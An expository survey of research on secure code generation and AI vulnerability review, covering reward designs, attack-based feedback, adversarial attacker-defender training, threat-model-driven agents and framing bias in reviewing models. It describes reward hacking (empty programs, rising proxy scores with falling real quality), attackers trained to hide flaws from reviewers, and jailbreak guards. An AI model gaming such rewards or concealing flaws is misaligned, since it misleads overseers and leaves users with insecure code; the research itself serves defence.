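In reinforcement learning the model writes new programs, so fixed labels are not enough and something has to judge each program. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (February 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to do this. Their method, SecCoderX, generates 24,000 programming tasks that each tend to provoke a particular weakness, and tells the reward model which weakness to look for. This resembles an oracle reminder, except that it goes to the judge instead of the model writing the code.

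Across four detection benchmarks, the reward model caught 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, and 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. Without the name of the weakness, the figures fell to 79% and 54%.

A model that wants a good security score could simply return an empty program. To prevent this, the reward also compares each new program with the one that the model would have written before training:

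$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

Here $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for correct formatting, and $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the reward model classifies the code as secure and 0 otherwise. The length term $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for a similar length, −0.5 for a somewhat shorter program, and −2 for one less than half as long or more than one and a half times as long. The last term, $r_{\text{ast}}$, measures structural similarity from 0 to 1.

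A secure program of similar length with $r_{\text{ast}} = 0.8$ earns $1 + 2 + 1 + 2 \cdot 1 \cdot 1.8 = 7.6$. A vulnerable one of similar length earns $1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2$. An empty program in the right format earns $1 + 2 - 2 + 2 \cdot (-2) \cdot 1 = -3$. The design suits repairs that take a few lines, such as an ownership check, but discourages repairs that need a larger redesign.

Wu and colleagues compared SecCoderX with earlier methods on CodeLlama-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Their main measure counts working code only if it is also secure. SecCoderX raised it by 2.0 to 3.5 points, about 10% of the starting values, while SafeCoder lowered it on all three models.

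Much of the gain comes from a benchmark without functional tests, where Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the code worked. On CWEval, which runs the code, the two Qwen models gained 3.9 and 1.4 points and CodeLlama lost 0.9. Using the learned score therefore avoided the damage that earlier training did, but the evidence that it makes working code more secure is modest.

### Attacks that run

A static analyser and a learned score can both be wrong in ways that a model discovers during training. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares both with a reward based on running attacks. In its system, FALCON, published in October, one language model writes short scripts, called probes, that feed hostile input to the new code. The probes don't specify the correct result. FALCON runs them in an isolated environment and records what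 happens, and a verifier checks the record for harm, such as a memory crash or the contents of a planted file in the output.

A probe script might open the planted file itself and report a leak, making sound code look vulnerable. FALCON rejects probes that replace the code under test or cause the harm on their own. In one set of experiments, it rejected 11.4% of probes.

For training, Le and colleagues gave functional tests and security equal weight in the reward. A program lost its security marks only if fixed rules found a violation in the record, so no language model's opinion could cost it anything. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with six security rewards. These are the joint pass rates on tasks outside the training set:

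| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser (REAL) | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned score (SecCodePRM) | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyser and learned score | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Executed attacks (FALCON) | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and static analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and learned score | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model improved on the reward it was trained with. With the smaller model, though, the static analyser's score and the learned score kept rising while the joint pass rate fell, meaning the model wrote secure, working code less often. Averaging these two weaker scores didn't help, but adding executed attacks to either one did. FALCON alone gives full security marks to any program that its probes fail to break. The combinations beat it, presumably because the other scores detect flaws that the probes miss.

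A second experiment, which involved no training, shows the same gap more clearly. GPT-5.4-mini revised its solutions to CWEval tasks over five rounds, using one kind of feedback at a time:

| Feedback | Improvement by the feedback's own verdict | Improvement on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Executed probes (FALCON) | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| Static analyser (CodeQL) | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
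| A language model reads the code | 16.0 points | None |
| A language model writes tests with expected answers | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

One reason may be that judging one event is easier than judging every event a program could produce. GPT-5.2 was right 88.0% of the time when it read records of attacks and 61.2% when it read source code. The benefit shrank on larger projects. On SusVibes, FALCON's feedback raised the share of solutions that met the security standard by 3.2 to 5.0 points for four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the best result was still only about 25%.

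FALCON's training runs used probes prepared in advance, so the attacker never responded to what the coding model had learned. Le and colleagues warn that a model may specialise in those probes, and they suggest generating new probes during training.

### An attacker that learns as well

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) presents Peer-Relative Policy Optimization, which does train its attacker. The method produces models that review code rather than write it. Four attackers and four defenders learn against each other, and in the main experiments each is an adapter on the same frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They train on Grimoire, an open-source bookmark manager.

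An attacker's round goes as follows:

1. The system chooses a programming task and supplies a working solution. It tells two attackers which weakness to add and where. In 30% of rounds it asks for a harmless change instead.
2. Each attacker edits the solution.
3. Software applies each edit, builds the application, runs its tests and tries a prepared exploit in an isolated container.
4. Four defenders, which don't learn during this step, read the edit and report how confident they are that it is vulnerable or clean.

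The attacker's reward is

$$R = F\,(1 - q)$$

$F$ is 1 if the edited application builds, passes its tests, still does the task and is vulnerable to the exploit. Otherwise, $F$ is 0 and the attacker earns nothing. $q$ is the defenders' average confidence in the correct answer. For harmless edits, the exploit must fail for $F$ to be 1, and the attacker earns more when defenders wrongly suspect the edit. Flagging every change is therefore a poor strategy for a defender.

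Pahwa and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures. Two attackers have to add a database injection flaw to a change that lets users filter their notes by tag. Both edits work and both flaws are exploitable, so $F = 1$ for each. The first attacker leaves the flaw in plain view, and the four defenders put their confidence that the edit is vulnerable at 0.81, 0.62, 0.74 and 0.55:

$$q_1 = \frac{0.81 + 0.62 + 0.74 + 0.55}{4} = 0.68, \qquad R_1 = 1 \cdot (1 - 0.68) = 0.32$$

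The second attacker hides the flaw better, and the defenders report 0.35, 0.28, 0.44 and 0.21:

$$q_2 = \frac{0.35 + 0.28 + 0.44 + 0.21}{4} = 0.32, \qquad R_2 = 1 \cdot (1 - 0.32) = 0.68$$

Training then compares the two attackers. The first gets $0.32 - 0.68 = -0.36$ and the second gets $+0.36$, so the second attacker's choices become more likely. Both faced the same task and the same defenders, so the difficulty of the task and the strength of the defenders cancel out. This comparison is the "peer-relative" part of the name. Comparing attackers across different tasks instead produced a reviewer that was 2.3 points less accurate.

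Two defenders then review one of these edits and learn from the result. If a defender gives the correct answer a confidence of $p$, and $\pi$ is the share of rounds of that kind, the main part of its reward is

$$\frac{1}{\pi} \cdot \frac{1 - (1 - p)^2}{2}$$

For a vulnerable edit, $\pi = 0.7$. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.71, 0.6 scores 0.60 and 0.1 scores 0.14. For a harmless edit, $\pi = 0.3$, so each correct clearance counts for more, which offsets the smaller number of harmless edits. Defenders also receive a small penalty for false alarms.

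Every 50 rounds the system replaces the weakest adapter on each side with one made by altering stronger adapters. Weakness depends partly on results and partly on how little an adapter's behaviour differs from the others'. Without this replacement and the preference for variety, the attackers used fewer ways of hiding flaws, and the final reviewer scored 1.2 points lower.

### Results on unfamiliar applications

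The finished reviewer is a single defender. Pahwa and colleagues tested it on new cases from Grimoire, which is written in TypeScript, and on four applications in Go, PHP and Elixir that it had never seen. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Reviewer | Grimoire | Four unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, no security training | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| The same model after fine-tuning on labelled code | 74.0% | 59.3% |
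| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| One attacker and one defender, both learning | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Peer-Relative Policy Optimization | 87.0% | 64.8% |

A trained reviewer with 7 billion parameters beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 15.8 points on Grimoire but by only 4.4 points on unseen applications, so most of its advantage disappeared when the application changed. Opus 4.8 had no extra training for the task, but it could revise written notes in its prompt as it went along. By October 2026, Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model.

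An accuracy of 64.8% is also far too low to be useful. When set to flag 10% of harmless changes, the reviewer caught 53.0% of the vulnerable ones in the unseen applications. If one change in 100 were vulnerable, only about one in 20 flagged changes would be vulnerable.

Pahwa and colleagues trained a separate agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, to search whole projects. They trained it on Grimoire and six other applications, then tested it on VulnGym, a benchmark of published security advisories for real software. To get credit for an advisory, the agent had to locate the point where outside input enters, the dangerous operation it reaches, and the path between them. It recovered 23 of 172 advisories. The same model recovered 10 after fine-tuning on labelled code, and 7 with no security training.

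Nineteen of the 23 were in the easiest of the benchmark's three groups, and only one was among the 31 hardest. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found four and seven of those 31 without this training, although they used different scaffolds.

The agent improved most at finding where an attack starts. In a separate task with 43 targets, it named the right file for the entry point 17 times, up from 4 before training. An entry point is usually where data crosses a trust boundary, so finding one is a part of adversarial reasoning that the Semantic Trap detectors never had to practise. The improvement may come more from the executed exploits than from the attackers' learning, because each exploit records its path and the defenders earn points for reporting that path.

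### Reasoning about attackers, or one opponent's habits?

In theory, an attacker that adapts should teach defenders more than a fixed one. Suppose the defenders learn that vulnerable edits tend to be long. That cue keeps working on fixed examples, but an attacker that learns will start writing shorter edits, and the cue will stop working. In the long run, the defenders can rely only on the flaw itself, because the attacker can't remove it without making the exploit fail.

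Pahwa and colleagues tested this by training defenders against attackers that had stopped learning. The resulting reviewer reached 60.8% on unseen applications, compared with 64.8% for the full method and 59.3% for fine-tuning alone. Most of the full method's 5.5-point gain over fine-tuning therefore depended on the attacker continuing to learn. Later defenders were also better than earlier ones at catching both old and current attackers.

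The defenders may instead have learned the habits of these particular attackers. Their score fell from 87.0% on Grimoire to 64.8% elsewhere, which fits this explanation, although a change of application and programming language would also make the task harder. Stronger evidence comes from training one defender against one attacker while both learned. The resulting reviewer scored 61.4% on unseen applications, barely above the 60.8% from training against attackers that had stopped learning. A defender seems to learn little that transfers from a single adapting attacker, and the benefit appears only with several varied ones.

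Transfer also seems to depend on the type of flaw used in training. When Pahwa and colleagues added the six other applications and more business-rule flaws to the 7B reviewer's training, its average on the unseen applications rose to 67.6%. Most of the gain was in broken authorisation, which rose from 61.7% to 69.0%. The added flaws included the one in the invoice function. If the reviewer had learned to think like an attacker in general, it should have depended less on practice with the relevant type of flaw.

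The VulnGym advisories are a good test of whether skills carry over, because they describe mistakes made by ordinary developers and not hidden by a trained attacker. The gain from 10 to 23 therefore can't come only from knowing the attackers' style. But the comparison doesn't include an agent trained against attackers that had stopped learning, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the attackers' adaptation.

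The same training also works for guards, models that screen prompts for jailbreaks. The trained attackers got past the guard trained alongside them 9.3% of the time, and past a guard trained against attackers that had stopped learning 18.6% of the time. This comparison favours the first guard, because it was tested on the same attackers it had trained against. Some of its training evidently carries over to other attacks, though. On a public set of 1,725 prompts that the attackers did not write, harmful answers got through 4.6% of the time with this guard, 9.2% with a guard that had only supervised fine-tuning, and 36.0% with no guard.

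The tests suggest that the defender learned more than memorised habits, but they don't show adversarial reasoning. The method gives the attacker its goal, the weakness class and the place to put the flaw, so the attacker learns only how to hide it. The defender never has to work out who might attack or what they would want. It writes a one-sentence reason for its verdict, but the 7B reviewer's reward depends only on the verdict and its confidence, so a wrong explanation doesn't reduce the reward for a correct verdict.

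The adversary is also unusual: a contributor who hides a flaw in a routine change. The customer who types in a neighbour's invoice number hides nothing and exploits an honest mistake. Training can still cover that mistake if someone has prepared an exploit for it. It is harder to see how training would cover the LSCBench case in which a password appears in syft's reports. Anyone writing an exploit test for that case would first have to decide who reads the reports, which means supplying the adversary model themselves.

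## Review agents that work from a written threat model

Some review agents write a threat model before they look for flaws. A language model reads the project and records who can reach it, what they control and what needs protecting, and the agent uses this to guide the rest of the review. In principle, this should help most with flaws like the one in the invoice function, where the danger depends on who makes the request.

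### The steps in Codex Security

OpenAI launched one such agent in October 2025 as Aardvark, which ran on GPT-5, and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes the basic process, and later versions let the team edit the threat model. For the invoice service it would go roughly like this:

1. **Analyse the repository.** The agent reads the whole project and drafts a threat model. The draft might say that customers with accounts send invoice numbers over the internet and should see only their own documents.
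2. **Scan the code.** The agent compares each change with the rest of the project and with the threat model. When a team first connects a project, the agent also works backwards through its history, which can take hours.
3. **Test the finding.** In an isolated copy of the service, the agent tries to trigger the suspected flaw, for instance by logging in as one customer and requesting another's invoice.
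4. **Propose a fix.** The agent writes a patch, and a person decides whether to use it.

OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* tells teams to review the threat model after the first scan and correct it to match their architecture, trust boundaries and business, so the first findings depend on an unreviewed draft.

According to OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, a useful threat model covers entry points, untrusted inputs, trust boundaries, assumptions about logins, sensitive data, privileged actions and the areas the team wants reviewed first. OpenAI's four-sentence example describes a public service for changing accounts, which accepts uploads and relies on an internal service to check identities. The example omits who might attack and what they would want, so it is less complete than the adversary model for the invoice function.

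OpenAI also wants the agent to show whether the rule behind a check holds, not just confirm that the check exists. Checking that an invoice number is valid, for example, would not be enough.

Patching, the last step, needs the most caution. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious, complex vulnerabilities. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers did not test Codex Security, and simpler flaws may be easier to fix.

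OpenAI released an open-source command-line version of Codex Security on 29 July 2026, according to *Codex Security CLI* (2026). OpenAI's *Codex Security* still described the hosted product as a research preview in November. Other companies have built similar scaffolds. At Cloudflare, three agents first write a description of the architecture, other agents each look for one class of attack, and validators then try to disprove the findings.

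### What OpenAI's figures measure

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that Aardvark had found 92% of the known and deliberately inserted vulnerabilities in a set of test repositories. OpenAI did not give a false-alarm rate for the test or results for any competing tool.

OpenAI's March 2026 figures compare Codex Security with its earlier versions. False positives fell by more than 50% across all repositories, and findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. In one case, repeated scans of the same code produced 84% less noise. Over 30 days, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million changes and reported 792 critical findings, about one for every 1,500 changes, and 10,561 high-severity findings.

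None of these figures shows how much the threat model alone contributed. During the beta, OpenAI also improved the way users supply context about their products. Testing findings in isolation removes false alarms too, and a stronger language model could improve every step. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to run the same model and validation on the same code with and without the threat model, but it has published no such comparison.

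### Antiproof: trust boundaries from the documentation

*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker as an untrusted party who interacts with a system across a trust boundary. Most projects don't publish a precise threat model, so language models read the official documentation to infer how people deploy the software and where its trust boundaries lie.

Antiproof doesn't ask a language model to read all the code. Instead, language models study past vulnerabilities and write detectors, which are small programs that search code for similar patterns. One detector finds the entry points where outside data arrives, and others look for dangerous operations. Let $R_E$ be the functions that the program can reach from an entry point, and $R_S$ the functions that can lead to a dangerous operation $S$. Where attacker-controlled input could reach a dangerous call, the operation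 becomes a candidate if the two sets overlap:

$$R_S \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$$

A language model then sets up a realistic copy of the system, and a second model tries to attack it. A small fixed program, which Shakevsky and colleagues call an oracle, decides whether the attack worked. To test whether an attack can read files, the oracle puts a random secret in a file and accepts the attack only if it returns that secret. This works like a security game with the oracle as challenger, so a false report gets no credit, however persuasive it is.

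Shakevsky and colleagues tested Antiproof on 66 known vulnerabilities, 20 of which criminals or other attackers had already exploited:

| System | Vulnerabilities found, of 66 |
|---|---|
| CodeQL, a static analyser | 6 |
| Semgrep, a static analyser | 17 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 37 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39 |
| Antiproof with GLM-5.1 | 59 |
| Antiproof with GPT-5.5 | 64 |

The figures for Codex and Claude Code are averages of ten runs, each limited to 30 minutes per target. Two other baselines found nothing, but they support only a few kinds of flaw. The comparison leaves out Codex Security because its terms of service prohibit scanning other people's repositories.

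Antiproof's score may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers studied more than 400 vulnerability reports from the evaluated projects and do not describe separating the flaws used to refine the detectors from those used to test them. Its results on previously unknown flaws are better evidence that the method generalises. In 50 widely used projects, the detectors produced 17,574 candidates, and the oracles accepted working attacks for 510. The researchers selected 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and 12 have received official vulnerability identifiers.

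The researchers removed or replaced parts of Antiproof one at a time and found that identifying entry points saves work but does not find more flaws. Without that step, the detectors still covered 64 of the 66 vulnerabilities, but the number of candidates rose from 32,705 to 47,280. Replacing Antiproof's own way of tracing connections through code with a conventional one reduced the number of vulnerabilities covered to 46. The researchers did not remove the written threat model, which Antiproof uses to classify and rank findings, so its contribution is unknown.

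### One file-reading function, two verdicts

Shakevsky and colleagues count a flaw as exploitable only if an attacker can reach it and gains a new capability from it, so the same code can be safe in one place and vulnerable in another.

Take a function that receives a file name and returns the file's contents, with no limit on which file. Let $F$ be the files that someone can read through the function and $B$ the files that person could read anyway. What the function adds is

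$$F \setminus B$$

meaning everything in $F$ that is not in $B$. In a command-line tool on a laptop, the user types the file name and the tool runs with the user's own permissions. If the user's account can open 40,000 files, the tool can open those same 40,000, so $F \setminus B$ is empty and the function is harmless.

The same code is a serious flaw when the function runs in a public web service that can open 3,000 files on its server, of which 200 are public pages. A visitor who chooses the file name gains access to the other 2,800, which may include passwords and customer records.

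| | Local tool | Public service |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the file name | The user | Any visitor |
| What that person could already read | All 40,000 files | 200 public pages |
| What the function adds | Nothing | 2,800 private files |
| Verdict | Harmless | Flaw |

The right fix also depends on the threat model. Limiting the function to one folder would protect the web service, but in the local tool it would only stop users from opening their own files. LocalAI, the program in LSCBench that loads files from a user-supplied address, poses the same problem.

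A threat model that says only "local tool" is also incomplete. The tool might open project files from other people, read whatever file a project file names, and copy its contents into a report that the user sends back. A stranger could then choose what the tool reads and receive the result, so the function that reads the file is flawed even if the tool runs only on a laptop.

A successful attack doesn't by itself show that an attacker with the stated privileges could carry it out. For example, an agent that types the name of a planted file into a local tool will get the secret back, but this only shows that the tool works. Antiproof tries to prevent this by having a separate agent first check the test environment and confirm that an attacker with the stated privileges can reach the code through the stated interface. This check depends on an accurate description of the attacker's privileges.

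### Antaeus: conditions that make an operation safe

*Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes the second system, which looks for missing access checks and leaks of sensitive information in C and C++ projects. The agents in LSCBench rarely avoided such leaks when nobody mentioned security.

For example, a function in libvirt, software for managing virtual machines, changes a timeout setting but never rejects callers with read-only access. Every line of the function is correct, so a reviewer can recognise the omission only by knowing that libvirt has read-only callers and that similar functions reject them.

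Antaeus has an agent summarise the whole repository once. The summary covers the software's purpose, the kinds of user or caller it distinguishes, the objects it protects, the information it gives out, and the interfaces that form its trust boundaries. Another step ranks functions by how likely they are to matter for security, which cuts the number to analyse about thirtyfold.

For each of these functions, the language model receives the summary and the relevant nearby code. It lists the security-sensitive operations, states the conditions that make each one safe, and reports whether the code meets them. In the libvirt case, the operation is changing the timeout and the condition is that the caller has write permission. For the invoice function, the condition would be that the customer owns the invoice.

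A language model tends to raise the same worry about many similar operations, so Antaeus compares each finding with others from the same project. For an unmet condition $c$, it calculates

$$\mathrm{cov}(c) = \frac{\text{similar operations with the same unmet condition}}{\text{all similar operations}}$$

If eight of ten similar operations lack the same check, the coverage is 0.8, and Antaeus will probably treat the omission as normal for the project and discard the warning. It keeps the warning if only one operation lacks the check. In tests, this filter removed about a quarter of the false alarms and no correct findings. It could still fail badly in a project whose developers forgot the same check everywhere, because the shared mistake would look like a convention.

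The researchers tested Antaeus on 35 repositories, each with one known vulnerability. A vulnerability counted as found if at least one of three runs located it and correctly explained the missing condition. The last column gives the average number of other findings per run, summed over all repositories.

| Method | Vulnerabilities found, of 35 | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Antaeus with Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 1,732 |
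| Opus 4.7, one function at a time | 9 | 2,009 |
| Opus 4.7 agent | 5 | 410 |
| Opus 4.7 agent with Antaeus's ranking | 13 | 1,060 |
| Opus 4.8 agent | 7 | 240 |
| Antaeus with GPT-5.4 | 14 | 3,606 |
| GPT-5.4, one function at a time | 8 | 5,516 |

Part of Antaeus's advantage comes from its ranking of where to look, which alone raised the Opus 4.7 agent's total from 5 vulnerabilities to 13. Switching to the slightly newer Opus 4.8 did not change Antaeus's own total of 20.

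The ablations are the best evidence that a written description of users and boundaries helps. Without the repository summary, the number of flaws found fell from 20 to 11 with Opus 4.7 and from 14 to 8 with GPT-5.4. Without the nearby code, it fell to 13 and 9, respectively. The results don't include the number of runs per ablation, but a single run of the full system with Opus 4.7 would find about 17 flaws on average, so fewer runs can't explain the whole drop. Both models missed the libvirt flaw without the summary but found it without the nearby code.

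Memory of published vulnerabilities probably doesn't explain the result. Seven of the 35 vulnerabilities became public after the models' training data ended. Antaeus with Opus 4.7 found four of those seven (57%), the same share as among the older ones, though seven cases are too few for a precise comparison.

The summary lists who can use the software and what needs protecting, but not what an attacker wants, so it is not quite an adversary model. The researchers also ran Antaeus separately for each of the two weakness classes, so the language model was told which kind of flaw to look for.

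The number of false alarms is a practical problem. With Opus 4.7, a reviewer would read about 87 other findings for each known vulnerability. Some of those may be real flaws that nobody has reported, since the researchers counted everything except the known vulnerability as false.

### When the threat model is wrong

An early mistake in the threat model can misdirect every later step. Suppose the draft for the invoice service says that only the shop's accounting staff can reach it, although customers use it too. Staff may read any invoice, so the missing ownership check looks harmless when the agent scans the code. If the agent tests the function anyway, it may log in as an accountant, conclude that everything works as intended, and therefore report no flaw and propose no fix.

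As with formal provers, a threat model mistake that makes the agent report a false flaw is easier to notice than one that makes it miss a real flaw, because a developer can dispute the report. OpenAI advises teams to edit the threat model first when findings seem wrong or are missing from areas they care about. For missing findings, this helps only if the team expected them, and a team that shares the draft threat model's mistake won't notice they are missing.

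Such mistakes can come from several places:

- **The code.** Codex Security drafts its threat model from the repository, but the same file-reading function could run on a laptop or a public server.
- **The documentation.** Antiproof relies on official descriptions of how people should deploy the software, and some will deploy it differently. Shakevsky and colleagues warn that maintainers sometimes dismiss a flaw as out of scope while attackers are exploiting it.
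- **The team's feedback.** When a user changes the severity of a finding, Codex Security can use this to refine the threat model. A developer who wrongly dismisses one finding could therefore make similar ones less prominent later.

The systems offer some protection against errors in the threat model. Antaeus links each item in its summary to files and short pieces of code that a reviewer can check, although a user or boundary missing from the summary has no link to check. Antiproof can use its threat model to rank findings instead of deleting them, so a reviewer with enough time can still reach the lowest-ranked ones.

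It is unknown how often these mistakes happen, because OpenAI's figures and the two papers don't measure the threat models' accuracy or test how many flaws the agent misses after someone inserts an error. Antaeus provides indirect evidence. Its ranking kept all 35 vulnerable functions and its comparison step removed no correct findings, so Opus 4.7 must have lost the 15 missed vulnerabilities while working out or judging the safety conditions. Some of these misses could have come from a faulty summary, or from poor reasoning based on a good summary.

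### Three models and one shared finding

Even with a correct threat model, the result may depend on which language model searches the code. In November 2026 the security company Echo compared Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects, using the same scaffold and validation process throughout. IT Business Net published Echo's press release as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026). Echo sells a product that runs several models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that one is not enough.

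*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that three models produced 446 findings. Echo then removed duplicates, false positives, and findings about unreachable code or documented behaviour. Of the 121 distinct findings left, 100 were each reported by a single model, 20 by two and one by all three.

That is good evidence that a single scan misses things, but it doesn't show that each model has its own blind spots. According to Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, each model ran only once per project. Suppose the projects contained 288 possible findings and each model noticed a random sixth of them. The expected numbers found by exactly one, two and three models would be

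$$288 \cdot 3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{6} \cdot \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^2 = 100, \qquad 288 \cdot 3 \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 \cdot \tfrac{5}{6} = 20, \qquad 288 \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^3 \approx 1.3$$

This almost exactly matches Echo's result. Some real flaws are harder to find than others, but the calculation shows that three runs of one inconsistent model could overlap just as little.

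Repeated runs of the same model vary. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recent vulnerabilities. Combining the three runs substantially improved coverage for most models. There is also some evidence of real differences between models. The consultancy SRLabs reports that four models found different kinds of flaw in the same two codebases, with Claude strongest at reasoning about architecture and GLM-5 at tracing data.

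Many of Echo's 121 findings may not be real vulnerabilities, which would also reduce the overlap. Echo tried to exploit the 55 that the models had rated high or critical. It confirmed 31 at high severity, while 11 did less damage than the model had claimed and 13 did not work. GLM-5.3 wrote the test attacks for all three models, so a failed test could also mean that GLM-5.3 couldn't write the attack.

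Two of Echo's examples bear more directly on adversary models. In the first, only Mythos found a flaw that let bad input crash a service. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack. In the second, GLM-5.3 rated an issue critical and Mythos rated it high, but GPT-5.6 Sol considered it documented behaviour. Echo rated it low after its own testing. The models may have assumed different attackers or deployments, or they may have judged the code differently. To find out, Echo would have to repeat the comparison with the same written threat model for all three, then run it again with only that document changed.

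## Whether reviewing models keep distrusting unverified claims

A review agent can start from a sound threat model and still miss a flaw because it believes what the code's author wrote. Suppose the invoice function is missing its ownership check, and a comment above it says that the gateway in front of the service has already checked who owns the invoice. The comment may be true, out of date, or a lie by someone who wants the flaw to stay. A reviewer who assumes an adversary would check the gateway. Author names and reports of earlier scans also need checking wherever an attacker could have written or influenced them.

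A reviewer who rejected every change would never fall for a false comment, but nobody could use the results. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms affected cURL, a software project that paid outsiders for reports of flaws. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports were low-quality AI output and only about 5% were valid. In January 2026, the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the payments would end.

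### Readiness to flag and ability to discriminate

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell flawed code from sound code from its readiness to flag either. Let $H$ be the hit rate, the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that it flags. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z(H) + z(F))$$

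The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity $d'$ is 0 for a reviewer who can't tell the two kinds of code apart. The criterion $c$ is negative for a reviewer who flags readily and positive for one who flags only on strong evidence.

A model can flag most flawed code and still be poor at telling it from repaired code. *AutoTrace* (Zibaeirad, Vieira and Zimmermann, 2026) tested seven models on 771 pairs of flawed and repaired code. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest hit rate, flagging 95.2% of the flawed versions, but it also flagged 92.6% of the repaired ones. Its $d'$, which measures how well a model separates the two, was 0.22. MiniMax-M2.7 flagged only 60.3% of the flawed versions and 45.3% of the repaired ones, but its $d'$ was higher, at 0.38.

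*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) presents two hypotheses about how text accompanying the work might affect language models that oversee other systems. A convincing account of the steps taken might make errors harder to catch, or a long one might simply make the overseer more likely to reject the work.

### Author names, task wording and earlier verdicts

In June 2026, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues tested this on code review in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, changing only the sentence that introduced each piece of code. They tested eight models, which were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3. The main test used 435 flawed C and C++ functions and the repaired version of each.

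Each kind of cue had two wordings, and each wording had a reassuring and an alarming form. The table shows one wording for each kind of cue. The last column gives the average gap in hit rate between the two forms, as a percentage of the model's hit rate with a neutral prompt.

| Cue | Reassuring form | Alarming form | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | A principal security engineer wrote the code | A newly hired junior developer wrote it | 18.4% |
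| Task framing | Recognising safe code avoids needless delays | Missing a flaw can lead to a serious breach | 33.2% |
| Earlier analysis | An automated analysis marked the code safe | It marked the code vulnerable | 23.5% |

Every model found more flaws when the task framing was alarming than when it was reassuring. Of the 144 gaps the researchers measured across models, wordings and programming languages, 133 were statistically significant.

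GPT-5.2's results for the framing in the table show what changed:

| Prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses the benefit of recognising safe code | 69.1% | 67.1% | 51.0% | 0.06 | −0.47 |
| Neutral | 90.1% | 86.0% | 52.1% | 0.21 | −1.18 |
| Stresses the cost of missing a flaw | 90.5% | 88.7% | 50.9% | 0.10 | −1.26 |

From the first row to the last, hits rise by 21.5 points and false alarms by 21.7. The model flags far more code, but $d'$ stays close to zero. If the warning had made GPT-5.2 read more carefully, the hit rate could have risen to 90.5% while false alarms stayed at 67.1%, which would have raised $d'$ to 0.87.

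The difference matters to a team that has to read the results. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes are flawed and these rates apply. With the reassuring prompt the model catches about seven of the ten, and with the alarming one about nine, at the price of some 215 extra false alarms. (Ordinary sound code would probably cause fewer false alarms than code that somebody has just repaired.)

The other models followed the same pattern. Across all 48 combinations of model, cue and wording on the C and C++ functions, each extra point of hit rate came with 0.99 extra points of false alarms. Some of the extra hits were also lucky. In nine cases GPT-5.2 flagged a flawed function only when told that a security engineer had written it, and it named the real flaw in just two. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about reviewers of proposed code changes. The paper's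 own reviewer and a commercial one, CodeRabbit, blocked malicious changes at nearly the same rate, but the paper's reviewer identified 1.38 times as many of the flaws that made the changes unsafe.

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the cues change how readily a model flags code but rarely improve its ability to discriminate. This is a convincing description of these tests, but the choice of test made the result likely. Even with the neutral prompt, all eight models were close to guessing, much like the fine-tuned detectors that flagged nearly every repaired function. A model that can't tell the two versions of a function apart can't get much worse at it, and any cue will change its verdicts on both by about the same amount. The prompt also told the models not to write out their reasoning and limited each explanation to ten words.

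It is sometimes reasonable for a reviewer to rely on cues such as an earlier scan. A reviewer who can barely read the code would do well to trust an honest scan. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a closer look at sound code should not produce more false alarms, but this holds only if the reviewer can recognise sound code. The stronger objection is that an attacker might have supplied the cue.

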